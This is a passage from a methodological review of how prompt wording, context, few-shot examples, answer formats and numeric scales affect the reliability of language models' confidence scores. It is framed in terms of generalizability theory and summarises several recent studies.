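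A researcher who studies credence, by contrast, has reason to count different answer formats as asking the same thing. If a model has a degree of belief about the Danube, that belief should influence the percentage the model writes, the verbal label it picks and the bets it accepts. Scores that stay stable over 50 wordings of the 0-to-100 request might reflect just a tendency to write certain numbers after certain kinds of question. Only other formats can reveal this. But the researcher must then put percentages, labels and bets on a common scale, and a poor conversion would look like an effect of format.

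Both researchers can use the same data. The theory separates the universe of admissible observations from the *universe of generalization*, the set of conditions a particular user wants to generalize to. Shavelson and Webb advise defining the universe of admissible observations as broadly as practical and letting each user choose a narrower universe later. If a G study crosses templates with formats, one user can fix the format while another treats formats as a random facet. The user who fixes the format can't draw conclusions about other formats.

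Fixing a facet also requires deciding whether to average over its conditions or report them separately. Shavelson and Webb describe a study that observed teachers during reading and mathematics lessons and averaged over the two subjects. Teaching differs so much between the subjects that the average may have distorted both, though a school principal might want that average. Shavelson and Webb suggest reporting results for each condition and for the average. A study that measures confidence through both percentages and answer-or-pass decisions could do the same, so that readers who care about only one format can find its variance components.

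### When wording matters little

Rewording had little effect in Messing's study of safety judgments. The study used 141 items, each a request and a language model's response to it. Three other models judged each response safe or unsafe under five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, with eight repetitions of each combination, for a total of 50,760 judgments. Wording accounted for less than 5% of the variance. The interaction of item and judge accounted for 43.9%, meaning that the judges disagreed about which responses were safe. The responses were fixed, so a new wording could not change what the judges were rating.

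Wording may matter more for confidence scores than it did here. The judges labelled 94% of the responses safe and agreed unanimously on most items, which left few close cases where a new wording could change the label. The universe of wordings was also narrow. A language model wrote them as equivalent versions of one instruction, and Messing warns that they may resemble each other more than wordings by different researchers would. Messing therefore treats the estimate as a lower bound.

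A study should report which prompts the researcher left out and why, as well as which ones stayed in. Above all, the researcher should not exclude a prompt because of the scores it produced. Keeping only the templates that agree with each other guarantees that confidence will look stable across templates. It is safer to apply the checks on proposition, evidence and answer before collecting any scores. If the replies later reveal a faulty template, as when the model rates the difficulty of the question instead of rating its own answer, the researcher can exclude it for that reason and report the results with and without it.

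### A few prompts standing for all of them

Even a well-defined universe contains far more prompts than anyone can try. Psychologists of language have argued about a similar problem since Herbert Clark's 1973 critique, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*.

Suppose an experimenter finds that people recognise 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. If the analysis treats the participants as a sample from a larger population but the words as the only words of interest, a significant difference may be due to a few unusually easy nouns. The difference supports a claim only about those 40 words, but the experimenter wants to make a claim about nouns and verbs in general. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that treated only the participants or only the words as a sample gave false positives at ten or more times the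 intended rate.

Running both tests side by side still does not keep false positives at the intended rate. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* explains this for brain imaging, and says that the correct analysis treats participants and stimuli as crossed random effects in one model. The equation for confidence scores does this for questions and templates. According to *The generalizability crisis*, few psychologists do the same for the stimuli, tasks or research sites over which they clearly mean to generalize.

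*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applies Clark's argument to language models, where researchers treat a single prompt as if it were the whole population of prompts. Noël studied a score, computed from a model's internal activity, that measures how well the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Computing the score requires some prompts that announce a test and some that do not. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and combined them in all 36 pairs, keeping the text of the tasks identical. Across four models, the correlation between the score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair. A researcher who used only one pair could have reported that larger models recognise tests better or that they recognise them worse.

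Clark's critics replied that experimenters seldom draw their words at random. According to Schuurman's (2011) seminar slides on the debate, Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) argued in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that experimenters often match the words in different conditions, or rotate the same words through every condition, and that this greatly reduces the bias. A crossed study of confidence reduces the bias in the same way when it compares two templates, because both receive the same questions. But this does not help with templates outside the study, because finding that template A gives higher scores than template B on the same 50 questions does not show how template C would score.

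### Templates that researchers write by hand

Researchers choose their materials, which can also be a reason not to generalize at all. Shavelson and Webb quote Loevinger's 1965 objection that test items come from "expert selection rather than random sampling". Loevinger added that a random sample requires a population whose members one could in principle list. Nobody could list every way of asking about the Danube. On this view every facet is fixed, and a study of ten templates supports conclusions only about those ten.

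Shavelson and Webb reply with *exchangeability*, a concept they take from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. A set of scores is exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability distribution the same. In practice, a researcher who hasn't yet seen the scores has no reason to expect template 3 to behave differently from template 7. De Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from a single unknown distribution. If the templates in a study are exchangeable with those outside it, the researcher can treat templates as a random facet without having drawn them from a list.

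A practical test of whether prompts are exchangeable is whether people could guess from the wording which would produce higher confidence. Few people could do this for ten paraphrases of the Danube prompt. But if another template included the hint that most people get the question wrong, it would be easy to guess that it would tend to lower the scores, so that template is not exchangeable with the others.

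The templates must also be exchangeable with templates outside the study, which is harder to achieve. Ten paraphrases by one person may be exchangeable with each other but share that person's habits, such as always asking politely or always mentioning percentages. They would then support conclusions only about how that person asks for confidence. Paraphrases by a single language model have the same weakness.

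Templates that share parts are not exchangeable either. Two of Noël's 36 combinations may frame the test the same way, which makes them more alike than two that share nothing. Treating them as 36 separate draws would have raised the estimated reliability from 0.257 to 0.629. The estimate would also rise if 20 confidence templates made from four opening sentences and five closing ones were treated as separate draws, so the analysis should treat openings and closings as two facets.

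Messing simulated prompts that are not exchangeable because some are much more variable than others. The projections for new designs stayed within 2% of the correct values, even with an eightfold difference in variance. This is reassuring about the calculations, but a simulation can't show whether five real wordings represent the wordings other people would use.

Noël answers the opposite objection, that the 36 combinations are so unusual that they create the variation, by citing two published studies whose authors each chose their own wording. One found a positive correlation with size and the other a negative one, and both results fall inside Noël's range. The range therefore covers what researchers actually do. Noël concedes, however, that the combinations were designed rather than sampled, so the size of the wording component is specific to this design.

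A study of confidence could check this in the same way by including templates from published experiments, or by asking several people to write templates independently. If scores vary more between authors than between one author's templates, the author should be a facet too. A researcher who has only one person's paraphrases can still treat them as fixed and report how the model responds to those paraphrases.

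## Template wording, context and few-shot examples

Experiments seem to disagree about how much the text of a prompt affects a model's confidence. Two similar wordings of a request for confidence can produce scores that correlate at about 0.85, yet changing the instruction before an answer can raise its average token confidence from 0.15 to 0.73. The experiments change different things and compute different statistics, and they rarely estimate variance components. To compare them, we have to work out which component each result reflects.

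### How far rewording moves stated confidence

Xia and colleagues compared ten ways of scoring confidence on 11 language models, using 1,000 test questions from each of four sets of factual questions. They put each question to a model with ten different requests for an answer, such as "Answer the question with minimal words", and turned off random sampling so that only the prompt could change the result. All scores run from 0 to 1. Their robustness metric is

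robustness = 1 − average over questions of (standard deviation of a question's scores across prompts)

The standard deviation covers only the prompts whose answers match the answer to a default prompt. On average, these made up 64% to 88% of the prompts, depending on the dataset.

Stated confidence had a robustness of 0.986, so a typical question's score varied by only 0.014. But only the request for an answer changed between prompts. The request for confidence that followed always had the same wording and usually concerned the same answer. When Xia and colleagues varied the request for confidence instead, robustness fell to 0.913, an average deviation of about 0.09.

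The 0.09 reflects changes in answer format as well as wording. Of the seven requests for confidence, three differ in numerical scale and two ask for verbal labels. Only the other two replace the word "probability", with "confidence" and "certainty", and the "certainty" prompt as printed also asks for a number from 0 to 10. Scores correlated more closely across changes of scale or key word than between numbers and verbal labels, so rewording alone probably moves stated confidence by less than 0.09.

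The deviation within a question combines the prompt's main effect with the question-by-prompt interaction, and in the second experiment it also includes the effects of format. The metric can't separate these variance components, and it contains no question component.

It also averages standard deviations, whereas generalizability theory would average variances. Averaging standard deviations gives little weight to rare but large changes. In one example, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters had to name the element with the symbol Ti. It gave equivalent answers under all ten prompts, but stated a confidence of 1 after five of them and 0 after the other five. If 2.8% of questions behaved like this and the rest never varied, the average standard deviation would be 0.014, the same as if every question had a standard deviation of 0.014. The average variance would be 0.007 in the first case,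 about 35 times the 0.0002 in the second.

### Why robustness is not reliability

Suppose that wording moves every question's score by a standard deviation of 0.09. For a single prompt, and for a user who cares about the level of the score, reliability is

reliability = question variance / (question variance + wording variance)

If the questions' average scores have a standard deviation of only 0.05, reliability is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0081), or about 0.24. Most of the difference between two questions' scores would then come from the prompts. If the standard deviation is 0.30, reliability rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.0081), or about 0.92, while robustness stays at 0.91.

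Xia and colleagues' results include a real case of the same problem. One of their scores is based on the probability of the answer's tokens. Another applies Platt scaling to that score, which multiplies it by one constant, adds another and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Platt scaling raised robustness from 0.94 to 0.99 on a dataset of science questions. However, multiplying every score by a constant shrinks the differences between questions as much as the differences between prompts, so it cannot improve reliability. The scaled score was also no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

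For the Ti question, the original scores ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 across the ten prompts, while the scaled scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.73. A user who saw only the scaled scores might conclude that the prompt hardly matters.

### Two wordings that nearly agree

A correlation between two wordings does take the differences between questions into account. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2026) put 100 factual questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worded the request for confidence in two ways. Kale asked the models to rate their confidence in the answer in one version and to accompany the answer with a confidence score in the other, both between 0 and 1. The scores from the two versions correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude, and at 0.84 and 0.86 when the models could search the web.

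If the scores have the same spread under both wordings, the correlation estimates the share of variance due to questions when only the ranking of questions matters. About 12% to 16% of the variance would then come from the question-by-template interaction and the residual, which cannot be separated with only one score per question under each wording. The correlation does not measure the template's main effect, because it would stay the same if one wording lowered every score by 0.20.

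This result is compatible with a deviation of 0.09 within each question, which gives a reliability of about 0.84 if questions differ by a standard deviation of about 0.21. Xia and colleagues measured the absolute size of the variation between prompts, while Kale measured it relative to the variation between questions.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on these correlations. With 100 questions, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.77 to 0.89. Kale also asked for the answer and the confidence together and does not report holding the answer fixed, so some of the disagreement may come from changed answers. Most importantly, the two sentences are so similar that they represent a very narrow universe of templates.

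### The same answer after different instructions

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answer fixed and changed only the text before it. They tested five open models with seven to nine billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, for a total of 20 settings. Each model answered every question once, and Kim and Kang then computed the token confidence of that answer in several contexts.

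To do this, they fed the model a context followed by the answer and recorded the probability of each answer token. The token confidence is the geometric mean of these probabilities. For example, an answer with two tokens that have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a token confidence of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Nothing in this procedure is random, so differences between contexts can't be due to sampling.

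In the *bare context*, the answer followed only the question and the word "Answer:". In the other main context, it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a short guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Mean token confidence rose from 0.149 in the bare context to 0.732 in the other. This is a large main effect of context, but two contexts give little evidence about how contexts vary in general.

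Token confidence rose by 58 percentage points from the bare context to the other, but comparing only the average calibration errors would have missed this, because they were almost the same, at 0.309 and 0.308. Confidence was on average below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings in the bare context, and above it in all 20 in the other.

The context also improved how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC rose in every setting, and its average rose from 0.568 to 0.757.

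This means that context interacts with question. Suppose a model is right about the Danube and wrong about the treaty, and that switching from the bare context to the other raises its token confidence from 0.10 to 0.85 on the Danube and from 0.15 to 0.70 on the treaty (invented figures). The right answer now outranks the wrong one. Adding the same amount to both scores, in log-odds or on any other scale, would have left the treaty ahead. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can change only if some questions change places.

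Converting the scores to another scale can remove some interactions, but not a reversed order. Kim and Kang also recalibrated the scores separately within each context, which removes any order-preserving difference in scale between contexts. The recalibrated scores still predicted correctness better in the second context.

AUROC does not measure how large the interaction is. It would stay the same if a context reordered only the right answers among themselves, so a stable AUROC would not rule out an interaction. To get a variance component, one would have to estimate the question, context and interaction terms together from the individual scores.

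### Which part of the prompt matters

Kim and Kang crossed four prompts with two markers, the word "Answer:" or "Guess:" at the start of the model's reply. The same answers appear in all eight cells.

| Prompt before the answer | Mean confidence, "Answer:" | Mean confidence, "Guess:" | AUROC, "Answer:" | AUROC, "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.185 | 0.229 | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.582 | 0.722 | 0.719 |
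| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | 0.608 | 0.663 | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.612 | 0.732 | 0.709 | 0.757 |

The instruction to give only a short guess accounts for most of the change in both mean confidence and AUROC. Asking for a probability matters much less, and its effect depends on the marker. With "Guess:", asking for a probability raises mean confidence from 0.663 to 0.732 but leaves AUROC almost unchanged. With "Answer:", it barely affects mean confidence but lowers AUROC from 0.742 to 0.709. The parts of a prompt therefore interact, and a phrase may have a different effect in another template.

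The short-guess instruction probably has an effect because a model given only a question tends to reply in a full sentence. Even if the model is highly confident that the answer is the Danube, it may give a low probability to a reply that begins with the bare name of the river. Its token confidence then reflects both its confidence in the answer and its probability of wording the reply that way.

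If so, a researcher interested in credence has good reason to exclude the bare context from the universe of admissible observations, and context would then matter much less. When Kim and Kang used the short-guess instruction instead of the bare question as the baseline, the average change in AUROC fell from 0.189 to 0.050. The change was also small (0.043) when the models chose from lettered options and every prompt asked for a letter.

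Holding the answer fixed can also bias the comparison between templates, because an answer tends to receive a higher token confidence in the context that produced it. Kim and Kang compared each answer with a second one that the same model generated with the short-guess instruction. In the bare context, which had produced neither answer, their average scores differed by only 0.008. In the first answer's own context, it scored 0.187 higher than the second. A G study that generates all its answers with template A and then scores them under templates A to D would therefore tend to make A look like a high-confidence template. Generating the answers with a prompt that is not one of the studied templates would avoid this.

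### Different wordings of the same answer

The wording of the answer, like the wording of the request, can affect a model's stated confidence. In another experiment, Kim and Kang replaced the model's own guess with an answer they chose, so that the model generated only the probability. One of their datasets, TriviaQA, lists several accepted forms of each answer. Stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the dataset's main form than for the first alternative, even though both were correct. Where the two forms were identical, the difference was −0.002.

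This is larger than the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Across all datasets, the main form of the correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer taken from another model. On TriviaQA the margin was 0.074, but when the first alternative form of the correct answer replaced the main form, the wrong answer received 0.019 more confidence than the right one.

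Plausible wrong answers are a suitable test because users mostly need confidence scores to catch plausible errors. The test may be severe, since another model had already given them as answers, and the models gave much less confidence, 0.183 on average, to an answer taken from an unrelated question. But on the questions a model got wrong, it also stated about as much confidence in its own wrong answer as in the correct one.

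These are differences between averages, so they measure a shift in level rather than an interaction. The alternative forms are nested within questions, because each question has its own. With only one form per question, researchers cannot tell whether a question scores high because the model is confident in the proposition or because the answer's wording is familiar. To separate these explanations, they would need at least two forms of each answer, crossed with the templates.

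### Wordings that produce no score

A change of wording can also prevent a model from giving a usable confidence score. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small open models (one to eight billion parameters) on five benchmarks, using five prompt variants and 500 examples for each combination. After each answer, they asked the model for its confidence in a separate step and recorded how often they could extract a number from the reply.

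How often Mistral-7B gave a usable confidence number depended heavily on the prompt for the original question, although the request for confidence stayed the same. On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, only 0.2% of its replies contained a usable number after a plainly worded prompt, compared with at least 94% after three other variants. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with up to ten answer options per question, the rate was 42% after the plain prompt and over 95% after two of the others.

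A G study that left out these gaps would hide one of the largest effects of the template, so studies should report the rate of usable replies for each template separately. Karmakar and Chatterjee point out that averaging the rates would give a moderate figure that hides an almost total failure.

They also compared asking for confidence as a decimal with asking for it as a percentage. On MMLU-Pro, five models overstated their accuracy in both formats. For four of them, the average overstatement changed by less than 0.10. For the fifth, Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 0.60 to 0.32, but the 0.32 comes from only one prompt variant because the others produced too few usable numbers.

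This comparison of average levels combines the main effects of wording and format, and it does not show whether the questions changed order.

### Whether larger models are more stable

The evidence is mixed on whether the problem fades as models grow. Xia and colleagues found that robustness improved slightly with size, and larger models' stated confidences agreed more closely across different requests. But the effect of context on token confidence did not shrink. When Kim and Kang repeated their main comparison on four models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, AUROC changed at least as much as it had in the smaller models.

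A model's training may matter more than its size here. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, AUROC rose in only nine of 20 settings. This fits the idea that much of the effect comes from how a model responds to instructions about the format of its reply. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the base models often ignored the requested format and Kim and Kang had to discard many of their answers.

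In ten models, Karmakar and Chatterjee found no clear relation between a model's size and how stable its accuracy was across prompts. The same may not be true of confidence, which can change while accuracy stays the same.

### Few-shot examples

The number, content and order of worked examples can affect a model's confidence, and so can any confidence values shown in them. Experiments often change several of these at once.

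Research on this problem goes back at least to *Calibrate before use* (Zhao and colleagues, 2021). Karmakar and Chatterjee cite it for the finding that few-shot prompts can bias a model towards certain outputs. One remedy is to estimate how strongly the model favours each label and subtract that from the label's score before converting the scores to probabilities. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) say in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* that this remedy is meant mainly to improve accuracy.

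A constant bias towards one label shifts confidence by different amounts on different questions. Suppose the examples add 1 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. A model's confidence rises from 73% to 88% on a question where it favoured "yes", and falls from 73% to 50% on one where it favoured "no". When the object of measurement is confidence in a fixed answer, a uniform bias towards "yes" appears partly as an interaction between questions and example sets. Averaging over questions with both kinds of answer could hide the bias completely.

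#### The number of examples

Dhar and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration error as they added examples to classification prompts. Accuracy generally rose, but calibration error changed erratically. On one dataset about when a model should use a tool, calibration worsened while accuracy stayed about the same.

Calibration error depends on both the scores and the correctness of the answers, so these results cannot be turned into a variance component for confidence. Adding examples also changes which examples the model sees, so a researcher would need several different sets of each size to isolate the effect of the number of examples.

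In *Measured or Real?*, the number of few-shot examples explained most of the variation in one small model's accuracy between prompts. We can't assume the same for confidence, but this result is a good reason to treat the number of examples as a separate facet.

#### Which examples, and in what order

Researchers may draw examples at random or pick those most similar to the question. Picking by similarity makes the example set depend on the question, so sets are nested in questions and the main effect of sets can't be separated from their interaction with questions. It may also change the evidence available to the model. An example stating that the Danube is longer than the Rhine gives the model information about the Danube's length, so a change in confidence after reading it need not be measurement error.

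Dhar and colleagues used both methods to test a small program that corrects a model's confidence. The program compares the probabilities the model gave to the examples in the prompt with their known labels, then adjusts the confidence in the next answer accordingly. It reduced average calibration error from 18.3% to 6.1% for Phi-4-mini with similar examples, and from 12.2% to 4.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with random ones. Some of the miscalibration is therefore predictable from the prompt, but these figures do not show whether it comes from the particular examples or would occur with any examples of the same task.

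One baseline they tested handles example order by averaging a model's predictions over five orderings of the same examples. This treats order as a random facet. If the orderings are independent draws, averaging reduces the variance due to order, including its interaction with the question, to a fifth. Reporting only the average hides how large that variance was, but anyone who keeps the five separate predictions can estimate it.

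#### Examples that come with other changes

The audit by Karmakar and Chatterjee includes a prompt variant with three worked examples, but that variant also words the instruction differently, so the examples alone may not explain its effect. The token confidence of a multiple-choice answer can be defined as the raw probability of its letter, or as that probability divided by the total probability of all the valid letters. Under this variant, the choice of definition changed calibration error by 0.25 on average, compared with 0.09 to 0.17 under the other four. A study of few-shot examples could therefore reach different conclusions depending on how it defines token confidence.

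#### The confidence values shown

Examples can also contain confidence values, as when a prompt shows a question about the Rhine, an answer and the number 90. A model might copy such numbers or treat them as a guide to the usual range. A request without worked examples can still include a confidence value. When Karmakar and Chatterjee compared decimals with percentages, they gave "0.8" as a sample reply in one request and "75%" in the other, so any effect of the sample value is mixed with the effects of the wording and the scale.

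None of these experiments isolates how much of the variance in confidence comes from few-shot examples, but a crossed study could. For instance, a researcher could draw six random sets of four examples, arrange each set in four orders, and prepare two versions of every arrangement, one with confidence values near 90 and one with values near 60. This gives 48 prompts for each question, all with the same instruction and fixed answer. Orders would be nested in sets, while sets and displayed values would be crossed with questions. Repeating the study with two and eight examples would add the number of examples as a facet.

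## Answer formats, scales and saturated scores

The answer format limits the replies a model can give. A request for a whole number from 0 to 100 allows 101 replies, a list of five verbal labels allows five, and a choice to answer or pass allows two. If all three formats measure the same confidence, questions that get high numbers should also tend to get confident labels, and the model should seldom pass on them.

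### A test with three formats

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested this on five Qwen2.5 models with up to seven billion parameters. Each model was given 500 questions from each of six sets, three factual and three mathematical, for a total of 15,000 model-question pairs. The labels ran from "certain" to "no idea". In the answer-or-pass format, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass earned nothing. Before the study, Ghosh and colleagues registered the criterion that stated confidence would count as stable only if every pair of formats had a rank correlation of at least 0.60.

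| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

All three correlations fell far short. The passes are especially hard to reconcile with the models' stated confidence. With confidence p, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive whenever p is above two thirds. Yet the models passed 26.8% of the time when they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. They may have been cautious about losing points, or the stated confidence may have had little to do with the choice.

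Part of the problem is a ceiling effect. Of the 15,000 numbers, 13,121 were 90 or above, so they were little use for ranking the questions. If we record only whether a number reached 90, the correlation would have been about 0.50 even if the models had passed on every question they scored below 90, because they also passed on some they scored 90 or above. It could have reached 0.60 only if the differences between numbers such as 90, 95 and 100 had also tracked whether the models passed.

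But a ceiling only pulls a correlation towards zero, so it does not explain the negative correlation of −0.069 (95% interval −0.111 to −0.030). A ceiling in the numbers also does not explain the 0.247, which does not involve them.

Pooling the models could produce a negative correlation between the number a model writes and whether it answers, even if the correlation within each model is positive. Suppose one model writes 100 for half of the questions and answers 50% of those, and writes 95 for the rest and answers 30%. A second model writes 90 for half and answers 90% of those, and writes 85 for the rest and answers 70%. The correlations within the two models are 0.20 and 0.25, but the pooled correlation is −0.27 because the model that writes higher numbers answers fewer questions.

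Pooling can also raise a correlation. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with a score computed from the models' internal activity. Calibrating both within each combination of model and question set raised their pooled correlation from 0.09 to 0.83. They attribute most of this increase to differences in difficulty between the combinations.

### Two formats within one model

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares formats within one model at a time, which avoids pooling. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and then rated the same answers in separate requests, once with a number from 0 to 100 and once with one of ten labels. Kumaran turned off random sampling. The rank correlations between numbers and labels were as follows.

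| Model | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | Harder science questions (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.36 | 0.46 |

None reaches 0.60, so pooling is not the only reason the formats disagree. They disagree even though the prompt printed a probability range beside each label, such as 0.8 to 0.9 for "highly likely", so a model could have used the same probability in both formats.

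Each model also decided whether to show its answer to a user or abstain, and these decisions agreed with its confidence scores better than in the Qwen2.5 study. For GPT-4o on the factual questions, the shown answer had the higher score in about 84% of random pairs of one shown and one withheld answer. Across the eight combinations of model and question set, this figure ranged from 46% to 88%, and it was near chance only for the two Gemma models on MMLU-Pro.

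The choice format is also sensitive to wording. GPT-4o abstained on 72% of the factual questions when told to be cautious, but on only 35% otherwise. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because the cautious prompt also included a warning that some questions had no correct option. That warning is new evidence about the answer, so the two prompts do not measure quite the same confidence.

### What a question-by-format component would add

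The correlation between single replies understates how far two formats agree, because wording and sampling noise also lower it. In the invented study with several formats, the variance components were 1.00 for questions, 0.40 for question-by-format, 0.45 for interactions with the template and 0.30 for sampling runs. If each format has one template of its own, single scores from two formats correlate at 1.00/2.15, or about 0.47, while the questions' exact averages in the two formats correlate at 0.71. This model would fail a criterion of 0.60 for single replies, although the two formats share most of their stable variance.

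Separating these sources requires putting the same questions and fixed answers to one model in every format, with several templates for each format and several runs of each prompt. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, for example, crosses people with models, templates, formats and a fourth facet. This separates 31 components, including a person-by-format interaction distinct from the person-by-template one.

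The formats also need a common scale. Researchers can place answer-or-pass choices on it by varying the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point, penalties of 1, 2, 4 and 9 points put the thresholds for answering at 50%, 67%, 80% and 90% confidence. The penalty at which the model starts to pass gives a rough estimate of its confidence, as long as it answers or passes to maximise points.

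### How models use a numerical scale

Changing the range of numbers alters the format less than replacing numbers with labels does, but it can still affect the scores. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) studied this with six main models on questions of general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual 0–100 scale, the models used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

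Dai and Wang then changed the number of steps. They measured metacognitive efficiency, which is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, divided by how well it could, given the model's performance on the task. A value of 1 means the confidence scores reflect all the available information, and 0 means they reflect none.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
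|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The 0–20 scale was best for all six models and for a seventh that Dai and Wang added as a check. Its advantage over the 0–100 scale was between 0.03 and 0.08. For GPT-5.2 and LLaMA-4-Maverick, the advantage was the same with and without random sampling.

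A 0-to-20 scale loses very little detail compared with a 0-to-100 scale, because its 21 steps match the multiples of five from 0 to 100, which made up 89% to 97% of replies on the longer scale. Dai and Wang suggest that models favour round numbers because these are common in their training text. In two open models, multiples of five received over 92% of the probability on the 0-to-100 scale but less than 70% on the 0-to-20 scale.

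The 0 to 20 scale may not be better in general. The efficiency measure counts a score as high if it exceeds 0.90 (or, in a second version, 0.95) of the range. Changing the scale can move a model's most frequent answer across this cut-off, which may explain some of the improvement. *I-CALM* (2026) also tried several scales, including 0 to 20, with GPT-4o mini on factual questions and found consistent results for calibration and its other measures. This test covered only one model and used different measures from Dai and Wang's, but it makes a universal advantage less likely.

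Unusual ranges give clearer evidence that the models choose numbers partly out of habit. On a scale from 60 (no confidence) to 100 (certainty), the models kept writing numbers near the top, and efficiency fell for every model. For Qwen3-30B, the middle 90% of replies covered only 3% of the range. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies fell clearly outside it.

Such habits can create a format effect when replies are converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A reply of 90 becomes 0.90 if the original scale runs from 0 to 100, but 0.75 if it runs from 60 to 100. If a model writes 90 on both, its measured confidence will be lower on the second scale even though the reply is the same.

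These results do not give a question-by-scale component, because efficiency summarises each scale separately. Two scales could be equally efficient but assign low confidence to different answers.

### Scores that hardly vary

*Saturation* is the crowding of confidence scores at the top of the scale, so that they no longer distinguish between questions. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which seven small models answered 524 trivia questions and gave their confidence as a percentage. On average, 91.7% of the scores were 95 or above, with individual models ranging from 72.4% to 96.8%. Two models never gave a score below 50, although all seven answered many questions wrongly.

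Cacioli calls this a failure of validity rather than calibration, because later rescaling cannot restore an ordering that the replies do not contain.

Saturation can also make a score look stable. Suppose a study asks a model 100 questions under each of four templates, and under each template the model writes 50 for three questions and 95 for the rest. If the same three questions get a 50 every time, all the variance lies between questions and the generalizability coefficient is 1. If no question gets a 50 under more than one template, the estimated question component is zero, and so is the coefficient. The robustness measure of Xia and colleagues would be 1.00 in the first case and still about 0.97 in the second.

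In both cases the scores hardly vary with either the prompt or the question, so the coefficient is a ratio of two small numbers and its value depends on a handful of questions. Even a coefficient of 1 would not help a user who wanted to rank the other 97 answers. A study should therefore report the size of the question component and the share of scores at the ceiling, as well as the coefficient.

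The question component in Cacioli's data was slightly above zero. Average confidence across the seven models was higher on questions that were easier for them, with a correlation of 0.50. Cacioli concludes that the models carry information about the questions that is lost in their stated confidence. However, the averages are calculated from the stated scores, so the scores retain some of that information. A few low scores from one model reveal little, but the pattern appears when scores are averaged over all seven. It may reflect which questions are hard for all the models, rather than what any one model is unsure of.

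#### A format that breaks the task

Cacioli also tried ten verbal labels. These removed the ceiling for most models, but for five models the share of correct answers fell from between 59% and 76% to below 5%. The wording probably contributed, because the instruction came before the question but told the model to classify how likely "the answer above" was to be correct. Kumaran used nearly the same instruction after showing the model its own answer, and it worked for most questions.

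Answer-format failures can dominate a variance analysis. One prompt variant in Messing's study of MMLU left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off. Messing excluded the variant because it changed the answer format. Scoring the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised prompts' share of the variance in the estimated average from 2.7% to 70%.

#### Saturation in one format only

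A model's confidence can saturate in one format and not in another. In Kumaran's study, Gemma 4 gave a usable number for 296 answers on MMLU-Pro, and 292 of these numbers were 100. The numbers separated right from wrong answers no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), while the labels reached 0.64. Qwen 3's numbers did slightly better than its labels on both question sets. A researcher who tests only one format might therefore conclude that a model has no useful confidence to report, when it just doesn't express it in that format.

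#### Measures that depend on the analyst

When many answers share a score, the usual performance measures also depend on the analyst's choices. One measure plots how accuracy rises as a user discards the least confident answers. If 68% of answers have a score of 100, the analyst cannot pick out the most confident 30% from the scores alone, and has to fill the gap in the curve with a straight line or a step. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that this choice can completely reverse the ranking of confidence methods.

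Calibration error has a similar weakness because it groups scores into bins. For LLaMA-4-Maverick on MMLU, Dai and Wang got 0.115 with bins of equal width and 0.078 with bins holding equal numbers of answers. On the 0-to-20 scale, the two figures were much closer, at 0.082 and 0.075.

### Raw probabilities and log-odds

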